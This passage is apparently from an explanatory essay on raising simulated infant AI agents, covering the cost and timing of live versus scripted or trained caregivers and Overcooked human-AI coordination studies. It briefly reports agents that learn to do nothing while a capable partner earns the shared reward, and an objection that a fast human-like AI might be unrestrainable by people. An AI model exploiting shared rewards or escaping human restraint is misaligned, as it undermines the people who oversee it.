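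| Parents' replies (Liu and colleagues) | Trained reward model | The learner's utterance | At once | Nine models per condition | No |

Scripts and trained programs can look after hundreds of infants, while people looked after one robot at a time. The main reason is that people's time is limited, and this could become a bigger obstacle as learners get faster.

### A second that lasts 17 minutes

Byrnes estimates how fast a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does could run. A computer chip can switch every half a nanosecond. Byrnes estimates, with low confidence, that most operations in neurons are accurate only to about five milliseconds, which is ten million times longer. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing many things at once, the AI would run 1,000 times as fast as a person and could live through 20 years in about a week. Byrnes adds that the true speed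 could be much lower, or higher.

Live care would take up most of the training time of such a learner, because people can't speed up:

training time = live hours + (all other hours) / speed-up

Suppose the AI spends 3,000 of the roughly 175,000 hours in twenty years with a live caregiver. At 1,000 times real speed, the other 172,000 hours take 172 hours of computing, for a total of about 3,170 hours, or more than four months without a break. Live care then makes up less than 2 percent of the AI's experience but 95 percent of its training time. A computer ten times as fast would save only about 155 hours. Byrnes expects developers to need several attempts, and worries that teams who raised their AI in a family would fall far behind teams who thought this unnecessary.

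This calculation assumes that the AI slows down to human speed whenever a person is present. If it doesn't, a reply that takes the person one second reaches the AI after 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of its own time. An infant that called as often as Baby-9, about every six seconds, would make some 170 more calls before it got a reply to the first, and would have little chance of working out which call had prompted the reply.

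The discount on later rewards makes this worse. If each step lasts one second of the learner's time and the discount is 0.99, as in the ten-cell world, relief that comes 1,000 steps later counts for

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

of its full value. A caregiver run by a large language model would cause the same problem if it took a second to reply. A simple script avoids it, since the simulator can compute the response within a single step.

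For a simulated infant, a designer could instead pause the simulation at each call, let a person choose a response, and then continue as if one second had passed. If the person needed three seconds per choice, the 60,000 calls that Butko and Movellan estimate for a baby's first ten months would take 50 hours to answer. This preserves contiguity, but the person would see only the paused moments, so they could not notice a bad mood building up and go to the infant before it called. The programmer would also be choosing the delay, which is one of the things a human caregiver was supposed to supply. None of the systems in the table works this way, and the method would not work with a physical robot.

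### Parallel copies, videos and families

One of Byrnes's alternatives is to run several copies of the AI at once. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and developers could then merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much as ten conversations in a row, especially if the topics differed.

Today's learners already get much of their speed from parallel training. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play a cooking game for a billion steps each, which took three to eight days. People play the game at five steps a second, so a billion steps would take a person more than six years. By playing at least 200 games at once, the agents gained experience roughly 300 to 800 times as fast as a person could. If a three-day run used 200 games, each game ran only about four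 times as fast as human play.

Copies shorten the wait for a result, but they don't reduce the hours that people must work. They also suit some kinds of learning better than others. Ten copies could each learn a different set of words and pool them, but it is unclear what an infant would get from merging ten relationships of 300 hours each. Merging the copies every hour would also interrupt the feedback that drives Petters's pairs towards security or anxiety, unless the same person looked after every copy. In that case, the copies would save no time.

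Byrnes's other suggestion is video, which a fast learner could watch at high speed. In support, he cites anthropological work that finds little direct teaching in most cultures. Viewers can choose what to attend to, predict what will happen next and later practise what they have seen. Byrnes believes that humans tend to copy those they admire, so people could also label the videos to show the AI whom to admire. He doesn't know whether this would work.

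Video is a poor substitute in attachment studies because, as with replayed care, nobody responds to the learner. A label that made the learner admire a particular person would also build in a preference that researchers studying attachment want to observe forming.

In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk argues that developers should model an AI closely on the human mind and rear it much like a child, in a caring and supportive environment. People have thousands of years of experience in raising children and a century of research on it, but no such experience with minds designed very differently from ours. Jilk also expects an AI that grew up among people to absorb their culture and see itself as partly continuous with humanity, though it might absorb their faults too.

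Jilk and three colleagues argued in a 2017 paper that drives towards social interaction may be essential to such an AI's intelligence as well as its safety. Byrnes agrees with them that researchers must first understand human social instincts and build them in, but is less convinced that the AI then needs a family.

Some readers of Jilk's essay objected that resembling a human is not enough. One pointed out that an AI with a mind very close to a human one could still think like a severely deluded person, only millions of times faster. Groups of people can restrain a dangerous member, but they might not be able to restrain such an AI.

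Speed also weakens Jilk's appeal to parents' experience. That experience comes from raising children who live at the same pace as their parents, not children who wait 17 minutes for every reply. To use it, developers would have to slow the AI down, which would cause the delays Byrnes wants to avoid. The disagreement is largely about how many hours of live care an AI needs. Researchers could begin to study this by giving infant agents the same drives and varying how much care they receive live and how much they only watch.

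### What 270 childhoods would cost

Each of the 270 infants in the first experiment of Zhou and colleagues lived through 5 million steps. If people had played the caregiver at one second a step, the total would have been

270 × 5,000,000 / 3,600 = 375,000 hours

That is about 188 years of full-time work, more than seven times the labour that went into the 2021 Playhouse recordings. One infant would take 1,389 hours.

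Participants in the cooking study earned an average of $10.74 for 31.2 minutes, or about $20.65 an hour, which is a realistic rate of pay. At that rate, human care would cost about $29,000 per infant and $7.7 million for all 270.

This is an upper estimate for two reasons. The caregiver can affect an infant only in cell 0, so one person could look after several infants and attend to whichever was in that cell. Researchers could also raise fewer infants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two caregivers, at the usual threshold for significance, they would need about 16 infants per caregiver. Those 32 infants would still take about 44,000 hours, and detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many infants. Using a learner that needed fewer steps would save more time than either of these changes.

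The work of writing a scripted caregiver depends mainly on how many situations the script has to cover, and hardly at all on how many infants it cares for. The three caregivers of the ten-cell world each need only a line or two of code. A mother who could talk with a toddler, which SEDRo's designers ruled out, would take far more work. Scripts therefore take the least work for large experiments on simple care.

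Trained caregivers cost a lot to train but little to reuse. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 practice partners for their main agent, each of which took at least three days on one graphics processor. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per processor, those 96 processor-days would cost about $4,600, excluding the machines that ran the games and any failed attempts. They also note that researchers had to choose the mix of partners by hand, which takes time and introduces the researchers' own biases.

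A program can learn to imitate human players from a small amount of recorded play, and can then serve any number of learners without further human work. For comparison with their own method, the team trained two such programs on 25 recorded games, which would last about 100 minutes at the usual speed.

But such imitations are less reliable than people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same game, found that its imitations sometimes got stuck and kept walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a stuck player move at random after three steps. An imitation of a parent might similarly get stuck behind a table while the infant cried.

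### Partners who know only each other

The cooking game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait 20 steps, and carry the soup on a dish to a counter. Both get the same reward for each soup. They can easily block each other, and they often need to divide the work.

Carroll and colleagues trained agents in this game through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents cooked very well with their copies and much worse with an imitation of a person. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in a particular direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and an agent would wait for its partner to collect soup from that pot while the partner filled the other one.

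Overfitting of this kind does more damage in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Carroll and colleagues give an example of a competitive game in which an agent assumes its opponent will play perfectly and expects a reward of 3, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects its partner to help it earn 8, but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake. A caregiver and infant are also cooperating, so both do worse when the caregiver misreads an unfamiliar infant.

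The team also tested the agents with 60 people. Agents trained with an imitation of a person did better than self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers discarded 41 games that were broken or in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, it just missed significance. People who know they are caring for a program may likewise spend some of their time testing it.

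A very competent partner causes a different problem. In most of the kitchens, agents that trained with an imitated person from the start never learned to cook well, because they could let the partner earn the shared reward. Carroll and colleagues solved this by first having the agents practise with copies of themselves, then gradually introducing the imitated person. An infant that shared a reward with a very capable caregiver might also learn to do nothing, which is another reason for a caregiver to demand more as the infant improves.

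### More partners, and less skilled ones

Strouse and colleagues reduced overfitting by training their main agent with a varied pool of partners. They first trained 32 agents separately through self-play. These agents started from different random connections, so they settled into different habits. The researchers saved an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. The main agent then practised with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the main agent had to adapt to them.

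The table gives the average number of soups a pair delivered per game. It compares two groups of agents: those trained with all three versions of their partners, and those trained only with the fully trained versions.

| Partner in the test | Trained with all versions | Trained with skilled versions only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
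| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The first row is better evidence than the last, because the pool contained other untrained agents but no imitations of people. The number of partners mattered less than their range of skill. After training with only four partners in three versions each, the main agent delivered 8.4 soups with the imitated person, far more than after training with 32 skilled partners. Going from 32 to 128 partners raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

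The improvement held with real people. In a study with 114 participants, the agent trained with the full pool delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, with a population that learned together, or with an imitation of a person. Participants also preferred it to each of the others, though their preference for it over the agent trained with an imitation of a person was only just statistically significant.

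Partners can differ in what they want as well as in skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent, trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues, whose human partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored this and added onions, which made the soups worthless. All the agents in its training pool had pursued the same reward, so it had never practised with a partner that had unusual preferences. A caregiver that had practised only with infants who liked to be held might make the same mistake with one who didn't.

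Researchers have also tried to produce different habits deliberately. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people cooked with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only one agent, CoMeDi, did better on average than an expert human partner, with whom people scored 3.25. When players' habits made a difference, 47 percent of the behavior CoMeDi encountered probably matched a single habit from its training. The rest didn't match any single habit as clearly, so a pool of partners may be useful even if it doesn't include the exact partner an agent will meet.

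More recent methods aim to let an agent adapt to each partner during play. *CooT* (2025) does this "in context", using what has just happened to adjust to a partner without retraining the network. In its human study, each participant cooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. An infant with this ability could adjust to a babysitter for an afternoon without losing what it had learned about its usual caregiver.

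### Variety for the caregiver, constancy for the infant

A pool of caregivers would poorly suit an infant that is meant to become attached to one of them. If its caregiver were repeatedly drawn at random from a pool of 32, the infant would spend about 3 percent of its time with each. It might learn what caregivers usually do, but it would have no reason to prefer any of them.

The method is much better suited to training the caregiver. Researchers could raise infants with different temperaments, save each one as a newborn, half-grown and fully trained, and have the caregiver practise with all of them. This would expose it to clumsy infants as well as competent ones, and might also prevent the kind of blind spot that Balogh's mother network had. Each new infant would then get one such caregiver and keep it. Results from the cooking game suggest that the younger versions would be especially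 useful, and saving them during training takes almost no extra effort.

Researchers would still need to vary the caregiver from infant to infant, so that a result did not depend on one caregiver's oddities. Giving each of ten infants a different caregiver of the same general type shows whether the type matters, while giving them all the same caregiver shows only what that caregiver does.

### Scripts for routine care and people for emergencies

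Some of the projects already described used more than one kind of caregiver or training partner. The Playhouse agent practised with both learned and replayed setters, SIMA 2 moved from human teachers to Gemini, and Hiolle and colleagues switched from a program to a person between experiments.

Carroll and colleagues propose another combination, in which people would occasionally play with the latest version of the agent and researchers would use those games to update the imitation of a person. Updating an imitated caregiver this way would help it keep up with a growing infant.

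None of the systems in the table used a script for routine care and called in a person only for rare events, though this combination could save a great deal of work. If people handled 1 percent of the steps in the ten-cell experiment, they would spend about 14 hours on each infant and 3,750 hours on all 270, at a cost of about $77,000.

That 1 percent could matter more than the rest. An infant that judged its caregiver only by emergencies, as some of Petters's infants did, would base its attachment on the person, even though the scripted caregiver fed it and played with it the rest of the time.

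The infant might also notice that it had two caregivers. To prevent this, the script and the person would need the same body, voice and typical delay, but the infant could still tell them apart by their manner. It might then come to prefer the person or associate the person with distress. Researchers could check for this after training by offering the infant both caregivers, one run by the script and the other by the person.

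An experiment on neglect would probably need the opposite arrangement, with people giving the ordinary care and a program ignoring the infant at set times. If people also had to ignore the infant, they might make up for it afterwards, as iCub's volunteers seemed to do, and spoil the experiment.
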